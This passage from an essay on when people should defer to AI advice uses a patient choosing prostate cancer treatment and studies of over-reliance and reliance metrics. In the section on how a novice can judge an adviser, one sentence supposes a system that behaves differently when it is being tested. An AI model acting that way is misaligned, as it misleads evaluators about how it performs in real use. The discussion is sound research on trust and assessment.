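A pre-emptionist could answer the first two objections by saying that these people were wrong to treat the adviser as an authority. That defends the theory but doesn't help the people, who can't tell from their own perspective that they have chosen badly. The third objection is more about understanding than accuracy. It matters a lot to a doctor who must explain a diagnosis, and less to someone who only wants to know which of two mushrooms is poisonous.

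Lange prefers a total evidence view. On this view the AI's output is one reason among others, though often a heavy one, and the user combines it with their own reasons. His detailed version is more deferential than that sounds. A user withholds or revisits deference on any of four grounds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been shown to work.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
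3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, the user defers. This is close to pre-emption with exceptions. A pre-emptionist could accept the first three grounds, since they bear on whether the adviser deserves authority at all. The disagreement is about the fourth, which lets the user's own view of the question count against the verdict. The arithmetic supports Lange here, provided users invoke this ground only when they actually know something the system didn't.

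An assessor can also use the list, because it contains the warning signs that an uncritical follower would ignore. Someone who would notice these signs and respond to them is not deferring uncritically, even if none appears and they follow the advice without examining its arguments.

### The four grounds in Daniel's case

**The domain.** Daniel used a general-purpose chatbot. On a strict reading, he should not treat it as an authority unless somebody has tested it on the choice between surveillance and surgery in men like him. Lange accepts that few current systems will easily meet his requirements. His best examples are narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Daniel can still consult the chatbot as he would a well-read friend. Its answer may well be good, because his question is common and published guidelines cover it, but he lacks the sort of evidence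 that would entitle him to stop thinking about the question himself.

**Signs of error.** Daniel would have a reason to hold back if the chatbot misquoted his PSA level or contradicted itself. Lange cites research in which language models' answers to multiple-choice questions varied with the order of the options. Daniel can quickly check for this by asking again in a new conversation with surgery listed first. He should not rely on the recommendation if it flips, though getting the same answer is only weak evidence that the advice is sound.

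**Disagreement.** Daniel's urologist would accept either surveillance or surgery, so she doesn't disagree with surveillance. She would disagree if the chatbot had told him that surgery was a mistake. A brother-in-law who thinks every cancer should be removed is not a comparable authority, so Daniel can ignore him on this point without being uncritical.

**Information the chatbot didn't have.** In the model interview, one of Daniel's passing answers was that he had forgotten to mention his brother's prostate cancer. This is the clearest reason for him to revisit the advice. Lange suggests either giving the system the missing information or weighing it oneself against the system's conclusion. Daniel doesn't know how much a brother's cancer should count, so he should tell the chatbot and make sure his urologist knows too. If he realises he left it out and does nothing, he is relying on the advice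 carelessly, even if the recommendation would have stayed the same. If it never occurred to him that family history mattered, he is less to blame, because a good adviser would have asked.

The fourth ground is easy to abuse. The man who ate sodium bromide had a theory about chloride, and he could have said that any source that warned him against it had not considered his theory. It helps to separate facts about oneself from theories about the world. A chatbot may easily lack the information that Daniel's brother had cancer, but it has probably encountered the idea that salt is bad for you.

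### Whether an AI can be an authority

Some philosophers deny that an AI system can be an authority of any kind, but much depends on the definition. Lange describes an older definition, which requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons. He also describes a functional one, which he attributes to Rico Hauswald, under which an authority only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. AI systems can meet the functional definition without meeting the older one. Lange finds it very plausible that they already serve as authorities, and he counts this against the older definition. A critic would reply that he is assuming the point in dispute, which is whether AI systems can be authorities at all.

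Boisseau argued in 2026 against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They see AI as a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other.

Critics who write about medicine are less willing to grant this. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that medicine looks for empirically grounded causes, while medical AI offers accurate correlations. They conclude that medical AI belongs among the doctor's tools. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems don't have. But they think that when a person has properly made an AI system part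 of their own thinking, the two can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) coins the word "Epistemia" for a situation in which plausible text from language models replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

An assessor can set most of this dispute aside, because reliability on the question is enough to justify replacing one's own guess with a reading. For example, a parent who has felt a child's forehead should still go by the thermometer, even though it has no beliefs or understanding.

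The objection about causes is different because it affects what an AI system is reliable at. Imagine that doctors mostly put men with mild cancers on surveillance. A system that learns only from hospital records will find that men on surveillance live longer, and may recommend it even to men whom surgery would have saved. It could give bad advice even though its predictions are excellent. A chatbot that accurately summarises randomised trials has less of this problem, since the researchers have already separated the effect of the treatment from the kind of patient who gets it. Daniel could reasonably ask which sort of evidence the recommendation he received depends on.

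### How a novice can judge an adviser

A layperson can't judge whether an adviser is reliable just by checking its answers, because someone who could check them wouldn't need the adviser. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts. Each has some equivalent for AI, though not always a useful one.

| Evidence | For a human expert | For an AI system |
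|---|---|---|
| The arguments | How well each expert answers the other's objections | Weak, because a chatbot can argue fluently for either side on request |
| Agreement from other experts | Second opinions from people who have judged for themselves | A guideline or a doctor counts for more than a second model, which may share the first one's mistakes |
| Appraisal by people who assess experts | Degrees, licences and professional boards | Regulatory clearance or an independent evaluation for this particular use |
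| Interests and biases | Fees, employers and reputation | Who built it, who pays for it, and whether it tends to agree with the user |
| Track record | Past judgments that later events confirmed or refuted | Measured accuracy on similar questions, or the user's own tests with known answers |

A track record is probably the best evidence for both surgeons and AI. It can be more thorough for AI, because a laboratory can test the same system on thousands of cases and count the errors, and no surgeon would agree to that. But the error rate applies only to the version and the kinds of questions tested, and the company may have replaced that version since. A model that does well on tidy exam questions about prostate cancer may do worse when a worried man types in half of his results and forgets to mention his family history.

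A good record is also misleading if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. Its score would then be accurate for tests but a much weaker guide to ordinary use. Errors that people happened to notice in everyday work are messier evidence, but they don't have this weakness.

*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) points to a tension between using evidence to identify authorities and then believing them on their authority. Many people decide that a chatbot is good because its answers on their own subject sound right. This is sensible for a nurse who tests it on nursing. But if Daniel came to trust it because it shared his dislike of surgery, he is still relying only on his own opinion when he defers to it.

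### Advice that people can check

A person who can check an answer has much less need to defer. Many developers have hoped that explanations would let people do this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the recommendation, and that most explanations don't.

In their main example, an AI says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, the user must either believe this or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. The two can then do better together than either alone, even if the AI is wrong more often than the user, because the user accepts the good paths and spends time only on the mazes where the drawn path fails. A bad path doesn't show that no good one exists, so the check can confirm the AI's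 claim but can't refute it.

A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI claims that one is the nearest, a path to that exit doesn't show whether the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

They tabulated 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. These five were mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. The remaining three were unclear, because people also did better than they or the AI did alone when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

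The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five successes. Fok and Weld also sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, and some of the sorting is debatable. They counted written reasons as a way to check answers to trivia questions but not to logic problems, though a careful reader might be expected to follow the argument in a logic problem.

The mechanism is still convincing. Most of the unsuccessful explanations showed which factors had influenced the AI, such as the words in a film review that made it classify the review as positive. An AI can pick out sensible words and still misclassify the review. It can also reach the right answer for a silly reason, and then the user either rejects a correct answer or has to start from scratch.

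Some claims in Daniel's advice are easier to check than others. The chatbot may have told him that his cancer counts as low-risk, which he can compare with the EAU's definition. It may have quoted death rates from a trial, which he can look up. These references help only if he opens them, since Emilie's licence number also looked checkable and would have fooled anyone who didn't check it. No document settles whether surveillance is the better choice for Daniel. If the chatbot made a prediction about his own cancer, he can verify only the percentage, because the outcome depends partly on chance.

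An assessor should therefore be stricter about claims that were easy to check. A man who acted on a false definition that he could have checked in a minute was careless. He is much harder to fault for missing a subtle error in the chatbot's reading of a trial.

### When a clinician and an AI disagree

Lange includes disagreement with a comparable authority among the grounds for holding back, but this doesn't settle what to do next. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss a hypothetical case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-validated AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely, and guidelines give no definite answer.

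There are three standard proposals for such cases, and each runs into trouble here.

Some philosophers think that a doctor ought, as far as the evidence goes, to adopt the verdict of a more accurate AI system. But Dr Parker has seen the patient, who is stable and frightened of bleeding after a bad experience with blood thinners. The system may have none of this information. Pozzi and colleagues add that claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated, and that it is clearer what accuracy means for a diagnosis than for a choice of treatment.

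Laws and guidelines commonly require that a human be able to overrule an AI, but they contain little about when the human should do so. Overruling a machine can also be disastrous. At the British theme park Alton Towers, five people were seriously injured on a rollercoaster after a staff member overrode a computerised safety system.

Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a second physician give an opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts the first physician's. That takes time, which a patient with a clot in the lung may not have, and the second physician might recommend something different from both.

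Pozzi and colleagues think the right response depends on why the doctor and the AI disagree, so they don't offer a fourth rule. If the AI lacks evidence the doctor has, as it does here, she can take its output into account along with what she knows. If both have the same evidence, they may be giving it different weight, for example by treating an old bleed as more or less serious. Or the disagreement may be about what matters most. They would also stop describing AI as an authority, because an authority's word is supposed to be a reason to disregard other evidence, and an AI's output is usually one more piece of evidence. They allow a few exceptions, such as systems that detect diabetic eye disease from images.

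In their example, Dr Parker might compromise on a short course of blood thinners, which is reasonable because short courses are an existing treatment with a lower risk of bleeding. Compromise is not a good method in general, though, because the middle option can be worse than both recommendations, such as driving straight on when one adviser says to turn left at a cliff and the other says to turn right.

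They also warn that a doctor and an AI can agree on a wrong answer, which makes the doctor more confident in her mistake. Other researchers have called this false confirmation. Kempt and Nagel's rule would miss these cases, since it calls for a second doctor only when the first one and the AI disagree. In the earlier arithmetic, agreement raised the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 95%, but only because the errors were independent. If the AI learnt from doctors' judgments, it may make the same mistakes they do, and agreement will be weaker evidence. The same applies to Daniel if his chatbot and his urologist both depend on one guideline. Their agreement would then be good evidence of what the guideline recommends, but weaker evidence that the guideline is right.

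A patient whose doctor and chatbot disagree can use the same approach. Before choosing between them, Daniel should find out whether they had the same information. He can ask his urologist what would have to be true for the chatbot's recommendation to be right. Her answer may show that the chatbot assumed a younger man, or that it gave more weight to avoiding side effects than she does.

### Deferring on facts and deferring on values

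Dr Parker and the AI could agree on every fact and still recommend different things. Both recommendations may be cautious, with the AI's meant to prevent the clot and hers to prevent the bleeding. A recommendation about whether to treat therefore includes a judgment about which harm is worse, even when nobody has mentioned values.

The track-record argument doesn't work for value judgments, because it depends on having correct answers to score the adviser against. A biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, but no comparable test can show whether a lower risk of metastasis is worth a higher risk of impotence. If Daniel says "surveillance is safer than I thought, because the chatbot told me the figures", he has deferred on a fact. If he says "I suppose my sex life matters more than the risk, because the chatbot recommended surveillance", he has deferred on a value, which no adviser's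 track record could justify.

Moral questions are harder because they are not only about what one person wants. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) examines proposals to replace hospital ethicists with AI. Developers would train a program on cases that ethicists had marked as permissible or problematic, so a good score would mean the program agreed with those ethicists.

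Byrnes and Robinson take their example from one author's work as an ethicist. A 17-year-old who had lived with HIV since birth began to refuse his drugs in hospital. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to continue. The ethicist explained that it can be right to force a single life-saving dose on a distressed patient, but this patient would need forcible doses twice a day indefinitely, and the long-term benefit depended on his cooperation. The staff then understood why his case was different and could explain it to his family. A program might have reached the same verdict and reported that autonomy outweighed health, which Byrnes and Robinson compare to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points.

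A language model could write a better explanation than that, but they think it would be a rationalisation. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Those reasons may have led other doctors to recommend one, but they aren't why he did.

This is a good objection to taking the explanation as a report of how the program reached its verdict, but a weaker objection to using the explanation. The nurses need a justification that holds for this patient, and an argument can be sound regardless of who wrote it or why. Fok and Weld make a similar point about facts, arguing that in a single decision, whether an explanation helps someone verify the answer matters more than whether it is faithful to the AI's reasoning. But the nurses would have to judge the argument themselves, and then they would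 no longer be deferring.

Byrnes and Robinson also pose a dilemma about authority. If staff may ignore the program, they will follow it only when it agrees with them, so there is no point in asking it. If they must obey it, nothing protects patients from its mistakes. With factual advice, staff can avoid the dilemma by giving the output as much weight as its record deserves. This helps much less with ethical advice, which has no agreed record. The program could still usefully raise a consideration that the staff had missed, but it would then be a prompt for discussion and not an authority.

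Letting someone else weigh values for you isn't always foolish. Daniel might ask his wife to decide because she can see that he is too frightened to think straight, and after forty years with him she has evidence about what he cares about. If he typed only his test results into the chatbot, its recommendation reflects somebody else's priorities or an average of many people's.

He can avoid this by asking the chatbot what a man would gain and lose from each option, rather than what he should do. He could also ask which option would suit someone who cared most about continence, and which would suit someone who cared most about getting rid of the cancer. The answers are largely factual, and he can check some of them with his urologist.

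## Measuring whether reliance was right

Daniel acted on a chatbot's recommendation about his prostate only once. Researchers who study how people use AI can collect much more evidence by asking one person a hundred questions with known answers, showing her an AI's advice on each, and counting how often she followed it and how often she should have. But they disagree about what "should have" means, so the same record can make a person look too trusting by one measure and too stubborn by another.

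### Grading by the result or by the odds

Many of these researchers call reliance appropriate when a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is then over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and have two objections to it.

Judging reliance by its outcome has two problems. First, nobody can apply the test until the result is known. By this standard, seeing the best doctor in the world was inappropriate if the patient then got unlucky. Second, the test can give opposite grades to identical decisions. Suppose two people with the same details apply for a loan, and an AI predicts that both will repay. The loan officer approves both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Her reliance on the AI would count as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other, though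 she couldn't have told the applications apart. Bioethicists rejected outcome tests mainly because such tests penalise unusual values, but these two objections would hold even if everyone wanted the same thing.

Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance. Reliance is appropriate in this sense if a person follows the AI when it is likely to do better than she would alone, and otherwise uses her own judgment. They imagine a task that a person gets right 60% of the time and an AI gets right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should follow the AI. Over a million questions, the AI would be wrong about ten times. If she always followed it, those ten cases would count as over-reliance when graded by outcome, but not when graded by strategy.

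Results over many cases are good evidence about a strategy, although a single result is weak evidence. If the loan officer often overrules the AI and is nearly always wrong when she does, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But where chance affects the result, even the best possible strategy will score below 100%, so a score of 80% based on outcomes could be excellent on one task and poor on another.

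### What the person could have known

The strictness of the strategy-graded definition depends on what information the person may use to judge whether she or the AI is more likely to be right. Fok and Weld describe several possibilities. In one, she knows only that the AI has been right more often than she has, so she should always follow it. Under that policy, the two together can never do better than the AI alone.

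She might also know something about the case. A camera's automatic exposure is usually right but can go wrong in snow, so experienced photographers often override it there. Or she might learn something from the recommendation itself. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, she can accept its positive findings and scrutinise only the negative ones. The AI's explanation could help too, though Fok and Weld think it rarely does unless it lets her verify the answer.

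Judging each case separately is worthwhile only if the AI's mistakes follow a pattern. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If the errors are random, nobody can spot them in advance, so the most accurate policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average and never follow it if it is worse. If they are systematic, as the camera's are, someone who knows the pattern can do better than either she or the AI would alone.

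An assessor also has to decide whether to judge reliance by the facts about the AI or by what the person had reason to believe about it. Suppose a man follows an excellent scan-reading system because he likes its logo. If only the facts about the system count, his reliance was appropriate, because the system was likely to do better than him. But he would also have followed a bad system with a logo he liked. A judgment of his competence therefore has to depend on what he had reason to believe, which makes strategy-graded reliance a version of the process standard. If it depended only on the facts, much uncritical deference would count as appropriate whenever the adviser happened to be good.

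### The switching rate and the holding rate

When someone's final answer matches the AI's, she may have followed the AI or reached that answer on her own. Schemmer and colleagues therefore want people to answer a question, see the advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. They think it also matters ethically whether a doctor who ends up with a wrong diagnosis gave up a correct one because of the AI or would have got it wrong anyway.

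They propose two rates, which they call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In plainer terms:

- **The switching rate:** of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she changed to the AI's answer.
- **The holding rate:** of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

Someone who could always tell whether they or the AI was right would score 100% on both rates. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) used these rates in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study of 46 people who had to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. With three diseases, a person and an AI can disagree and both be wrong, and neither rate covers those cases. Under outcome grading, as Fok and Weld point out, someone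 who rejects the AI's wrong answer in favour of a different wrong answer has technically relied appropriately.

Yes-or-no questions avoid that complication. Suppose that a junior doctor looks at 100 X-rays and decides whether each shows a fracture. She then sees an AI's answer and decides again. The figures are invented:

| Who is right at first | Cases | What the doctor does | Correct final answers |
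|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps the shared answer | 60 |
| Only the AI | 25 | Switches in 15, holds firm in 10 | 15 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | Holds firm in 6, switches in 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | Keeps the shared answer | 0 |

Alone, the doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. Her switching rate (15/25) and holding rate (6/10) are both 60%. The AI's advice raises her accuracy to 81%, but she would have reached 85% by copying it every time.

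The equal rates are a little misleading because the two situations weren't equally common. She missed ten corrections and gave up only four correct answers. If she had copied the AI in every disagreement, her switching rate would have risen to 100%, her holding rate would have fallen to zero, and her accuracy would have risen to 85%. Judged by accuracy alone, she would have improved, even though she would have stopped using her own judgment.

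Researchers should therefore report the switching rate and the holding rate separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher switching rate than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI. But they had a lower holding rate than people who saw no explanation.

### Following too rarely, or in the wrong cases

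The doctor can look too trusting or too stubborn, depending on how her reliance is measured. Graded by outcome over all 100 X-rays, she seems too trusting, because she ended up agreeing with the AI in nine of the 15 cases where it was wrong (60%) but rejected its answer in only ten of the 85 where it was right (12%). In the 35 cases where they initially disagreed, she seems too stubborn, because the AI was right 25 times and she followed it only 19 times.

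*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this sort of contradiction. When people working with an AI do better than they would alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who graded such results by outcome found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses the cases in which to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that her final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from her first one:

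*reliance level* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her first answer)

For the doctor this is 19/35, or about 54%. To judge whether that is too high or too low, they compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information (the X-ray, both answers and any explanation) and uses it as well as possible. This decision-maker may choose only between the doctor's first answer and the AI's.

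The comparison needs a few more quantities. For now, assume that the information fully revealed who was right in every disagreement.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, *R*₀ | The better of two fixed policies: always use the person's first answer, or always use the AI's | 85% |
| Benchmark, *R* | The ideal decision-maker's score when choosing case by case | 60 + 25 + 10 = 95% |
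| Possible gain, Δ = *R* − *R*₀ | The most that choosing case by case can add | 10 points |
| Appropriate reliance level | How often the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in a disagreement | 25/35, about 71% |
| Restricted benchmark, *R*ₘ | The best score possible at the person's actual reliance level | 89% |
| Actual performance, *B* | The person's final score | 81% |

The benchmark is 95% rather than 100% because both answers were wrong in five cases. For the restricted benchmark, the ideal decision-maker must follow the AI in exactly 19 disagreements, the same number as the doctor did, and will choose 19 of the 25 in which the AI was right. The ideal decision-maker keeps the doctor's answer in the other 16 disagreements, and that answer is right in ten and wrong in six. The score is 60 + 19 + 10 = 89.

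Someone over-relies if her reliance level is above the appropriate one and under-relies if it is below, so the doctor under-relied. Guo and colleagues then divide her shortfall into two losses:

- **Reliance loss** is the cost of following the AI too often or too rarely: (*R* − *R*ₘ)/Δ = (95 − 89)/10 = 0.6.
- **Discrimination loss** is the cost of following it in the wrong cases: (*R*ₘ − *B*)/Δ = (89 − 81)/10 = 0.8.

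Both are fractions of the possible gain. They add up to 1.4, and a total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline. On these figures, the doctor's bigger problem is that she can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject. Learning to recognise its mistakes would help her more than being told to trust it more.

Separating how often people follow an AI from which questions they follow it on can change how an experiment's results are explained. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study that used questions from the American law school admission test. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it somewhat too often, but that lowered their performance only a little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

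The losses also reflect how much an error in reliance matters. If the AI is only slightly more likely than the person to be right, it hardly matters which of them she follows, so even a reliance level far from the appropriate one may produce almost no loss. Outcome grading, by contrast, counts each wrong choice in full, however close the odds were.

### Why the verdicts differ

The 95% benchmark generously assumes that the doctor could have worked out who was right in all 35 disagreements. If she knew only the track records, 70% for herself and 85% for the AI, every disagreement would look the same to her, and she should follow the AI in all 35. The appropriate reliance level would then rise to 35/35, and the benchmark would fall to 85%, the same as the baseline. The possible gain would be zero, so the two losses, which are divided by that gain, would be undefined. We could only say that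 she finished four points below the 85% she could have reached by always following the AI.

The table below grades the 35 disagreements by outcome, and then by strategy on the assumption that she knew only the track records.

| What happened | Cases | Graded by outcome | Graded by strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She switched and the AI was right | 15 | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| She switched and the AI was wrong | 4 | Over-reliance | Appropriate |
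| She held firm and was right | 6 | Appropriate | Under-reliance |
| She held firm and was wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |

The grades conflict in the ten cases where the AI was wrong. Outcome grading gives the doctor credit for the six correct answers she kept. But if her only evidence was the track records, she ignored the better adviser and got lucky. On that evidence, she also did nothing wrong in the four cases where she switched to a wrong answer.

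A real doctor knows more than the track records but can't always work out who is right. Suppose 12 of the 35 disagreements were about wrists, which the AI is poor at, and the doctor was right in eight of them. In the other 23 disagreements, the AI was right 21 times. If she knows about this weakness, her best policy is to trust herself on wrists and the AI on everything else, for an accuracy of 60 + 8 + 21 = 89%. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 23/35. If she follows the AI on a wrist anyway, she has relied on it badly, even if it turns out to be right.

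Guo and colleagues have the same difficulty when they estimate a benchmark from real data. If every case is unique, they can calculate an upper bound by assuming the ideal decision-maker knows how each recorded case turned out. They can calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group. The 95% in the example is such an upper bound, and the 89% is closer to a lower bound. They mainly used the upper bound in their reanalyses, and report that their conclusions also held when they grouped the cases.

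The doctor's score of 81% suggests some ability to recognise the AI's mistakes, since she would have scored about 78% on average if she had picked her 19 switches at random. But someone choosing at random would do at least as well as she did about one time in four, so 35 disagreements are too few to rule out that she had no such ability.

The right advice to her depends on resolving this uncertainty. If people can learn to recognise the AI's mistakes, she should practise doing so. Otherwise, she should follow the AI, and the six times she was right to resist it don't justify her habit of resisting. An assessor who calls someone's reliance right or wrong should therefore state what they assume the person could have known.

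Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, which is often unrealistic. Guo and colleagues' framework allows a researcher to score decisions by their payoff instead. Suppose that in the six cases where the doctor correctly kept her own answer, a mistake would have done ten times as much harm as in any other case, perhaps because the patients had spinal injuries. Copying the AI throughout would have done 9 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 69 units of harm, while the doctor's own decisions would have done only 19, even though she made 19 mistakes to the AI's 15.

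### What studies measure now

Researchers haven't settled on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In ten, researchers graded people's final answers by outcome, without checking whether the AI had changed anyone's mind. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used what the review calls a dominance view, which considers whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

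"Over-reliance" has no fixed meaning. The junior doctor ended up agreeing with 9 of the AI's 15 wrong recommendations, so by one measure her over-reliance is 60%. By another it is 40%, because she gave up 4 of the 10 correct first answers that the AI contradicted. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same four answers by all 35 disagreements, which gives 11%. On the dominance view, changing a wrong answer to the AI's correct one is "beneficial over-reliance", though most other researchers would call it appropriate. A reader can't compare over-reliance figures from two studies without checking how each was calculated.

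Researchers still use outcome grading. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise the appropriate reliance score.

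The experiments also don't closely resemble ordinary life. Of the 22 in the review, 20 used lay people or paid online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. About a third only simulated the AI. Most of the tasks had a fixed correct answer, and most of the studies measured one-off interactions. Raees and Papangelis think generative AI may need different measures because its output often has no fixed correct answer.

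### When there is no first opinion

Twenty of the 22 experiments recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, but hardly anyone does this outside the laboratory. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real decisions people don't make an independent judgment before seeing the AI's, and that asking them to do so first may lead them to stick to their initial answer. They therefore use only the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the correct answer.

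These are enough to count how often someone accepted or rejected good and bad advice. The junior doctor accepted 75 correct recommendations and 9 wrong ones, and rejected 10 correct ones and 6 wrong ones. Her accuracy was 81%, counting the 75 correct recommendations she accepted and the 6 wrong ones she rejected. But without her first answers, nobody could tell that she had already been right in 60 of those 75 cases, so her switching and holding rates would be unknown.

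Schoeffer and colleagues warn against using people's accuracy to infer how they relied on an AI. Suppose a colleague of the doctor's accepts 96 of the AI's 100 recommendations, including all 15 wrong ones, and rejects four correct ones. He also scores 81%, but he caught none of the AI's mistakes. Good reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations let them recognise every correct answer. Both accept its advice exactly when it is right, so their outcome-graded reliance is almost perfect. One is 80% accurate alone and 82% accurate with the AI, while the other improves from 50% to 55%.

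Daniel's first opinion is unknown. If he already preferred surveillance, the chatbot only agreed with him, and Schemmer and colleagues would leave his case out. His recollection isn't much help, because he may wrongly remember having wanted surveillance all along. The wording of his first message would be better evidence. If he typed "can I avoid surgery?", he was probably already leaning against surgery.

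### Single decisions and decisions about values

Even with a record of Daniel's first opinion, an assessor could learn little about one decision from the rates. A switching rate calculated from a single case can only be 0% or 100%. Guo and colleagues' losses compare expected scores, so calculating them also requires a whole set of decisions.

Strategy grading can in principle apply to a single decision, since the odds exist before the result does. But the odds are hard to estimate here, because Daniel has no track record in choosing cancer treatments and the chatbot's record depends on which questions the assessor counts as similar to his. An assessor can reasonably say that Daniel had good or poor grounds for expecting sound advice, but can't justify an exact probability.

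A bigger problem is that all these measures require a correct answer, and Daniel's choice has none because it depends on his values. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. It also cites research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Daniel may have done that if he hoped to avoid surgery. An assessor could still check the factual claims in the chatbot's answer, such as the death rates it quoted, and see whether Daniel accepted any false ones.

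Conversations with chatbots are also harder to break into separate pieces of advice. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that a user might accept a chatbot's argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse, and that the chatbot's influence can build up over many turns. They suggest tracking how much of the chatbot's output people adopt as a conversation goes on and, in controlled studies, planting errors in that output to see whether people check it.

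For open-ended questions, they would call reliance on the chatbot appropriate if the person got the outcome they wanted, and over-reliance if they didn't. This respects people's different aims, which improves on grading everyone against one answer. But it still grades by outcome, so Fok and Weld's objections apply in full. If two men with identical test results follow the same advice to choose surveillance, and the cancer spreads in only one of them, only that man will count as having over-relied, and it could take 15 years to find out which man that is.

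Their suggestion to record whether people open the sources a chatbot cites, or ask follow-up questions, would be more useful for assessing Daniel. These records show something about how he decided, and they exist before anyone knows how his cancer will turn out. But they are easy to misread. Daniel could open a trial report and close it without reading it, or skip the link because his urologist had already given him the same figures.

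## How uncritical deference shows in experiments

An experimenter can give people wrong advice on purpose and see what they do with it, which Daniel's urologist can't. Researchers have tried this on members of the public and on doctors, and both groups accepted a good deal of the wrong advice. But anyone who sensibly relies on a good adviser will do worse when someone secretly tampers with the advice, so a drop in performance doesn't by itself show that a person relied on it uncritically.

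### What an assessor can look for

Uncritical deference tends to leave four traces:

- The person accepts right and wrong advice at about the same rate.
- They accept it just as readily when the question leaves the area in which the system works well.
- They can't say what would make them reject it.
- Consulting the system makes them more confident but no more accurate.

Comparing how often someone accepts right and wrong advice requires many questions with known answers. The comparison is also unfair to them if nobody could have spotted the errors in the advice.

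An assessor can ask about the system's limits even after a single decision. Daniel might say that he trusts the chatbot to explain what a PSA level means but wouldn't trust it to read his MRI scan. If he trusted it equally with both because "it knows everything", he would have no reason to rely on it less when a question was beyond its abilities.

The question "What would make you reject this advice?" also works for a single decision. A good answer names something Daniel could find out in time, such as his urologist telling him that the tumour was a higher grade than he had typed in. "If it turned out to be wrong" is a poor answer, because he might learn that only after the cancer had spread. People can invent a good answer on the spot, so it also helps to ask whether he ever looked for the thing he names.

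Extra confidence is reasonable after consulting an adviser with a good record, but it is suspicious if bad advice raises confidence as much as good advice does.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They looked for it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, suppose a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Many people would say the pen costs 20 cents, but it costs 10.

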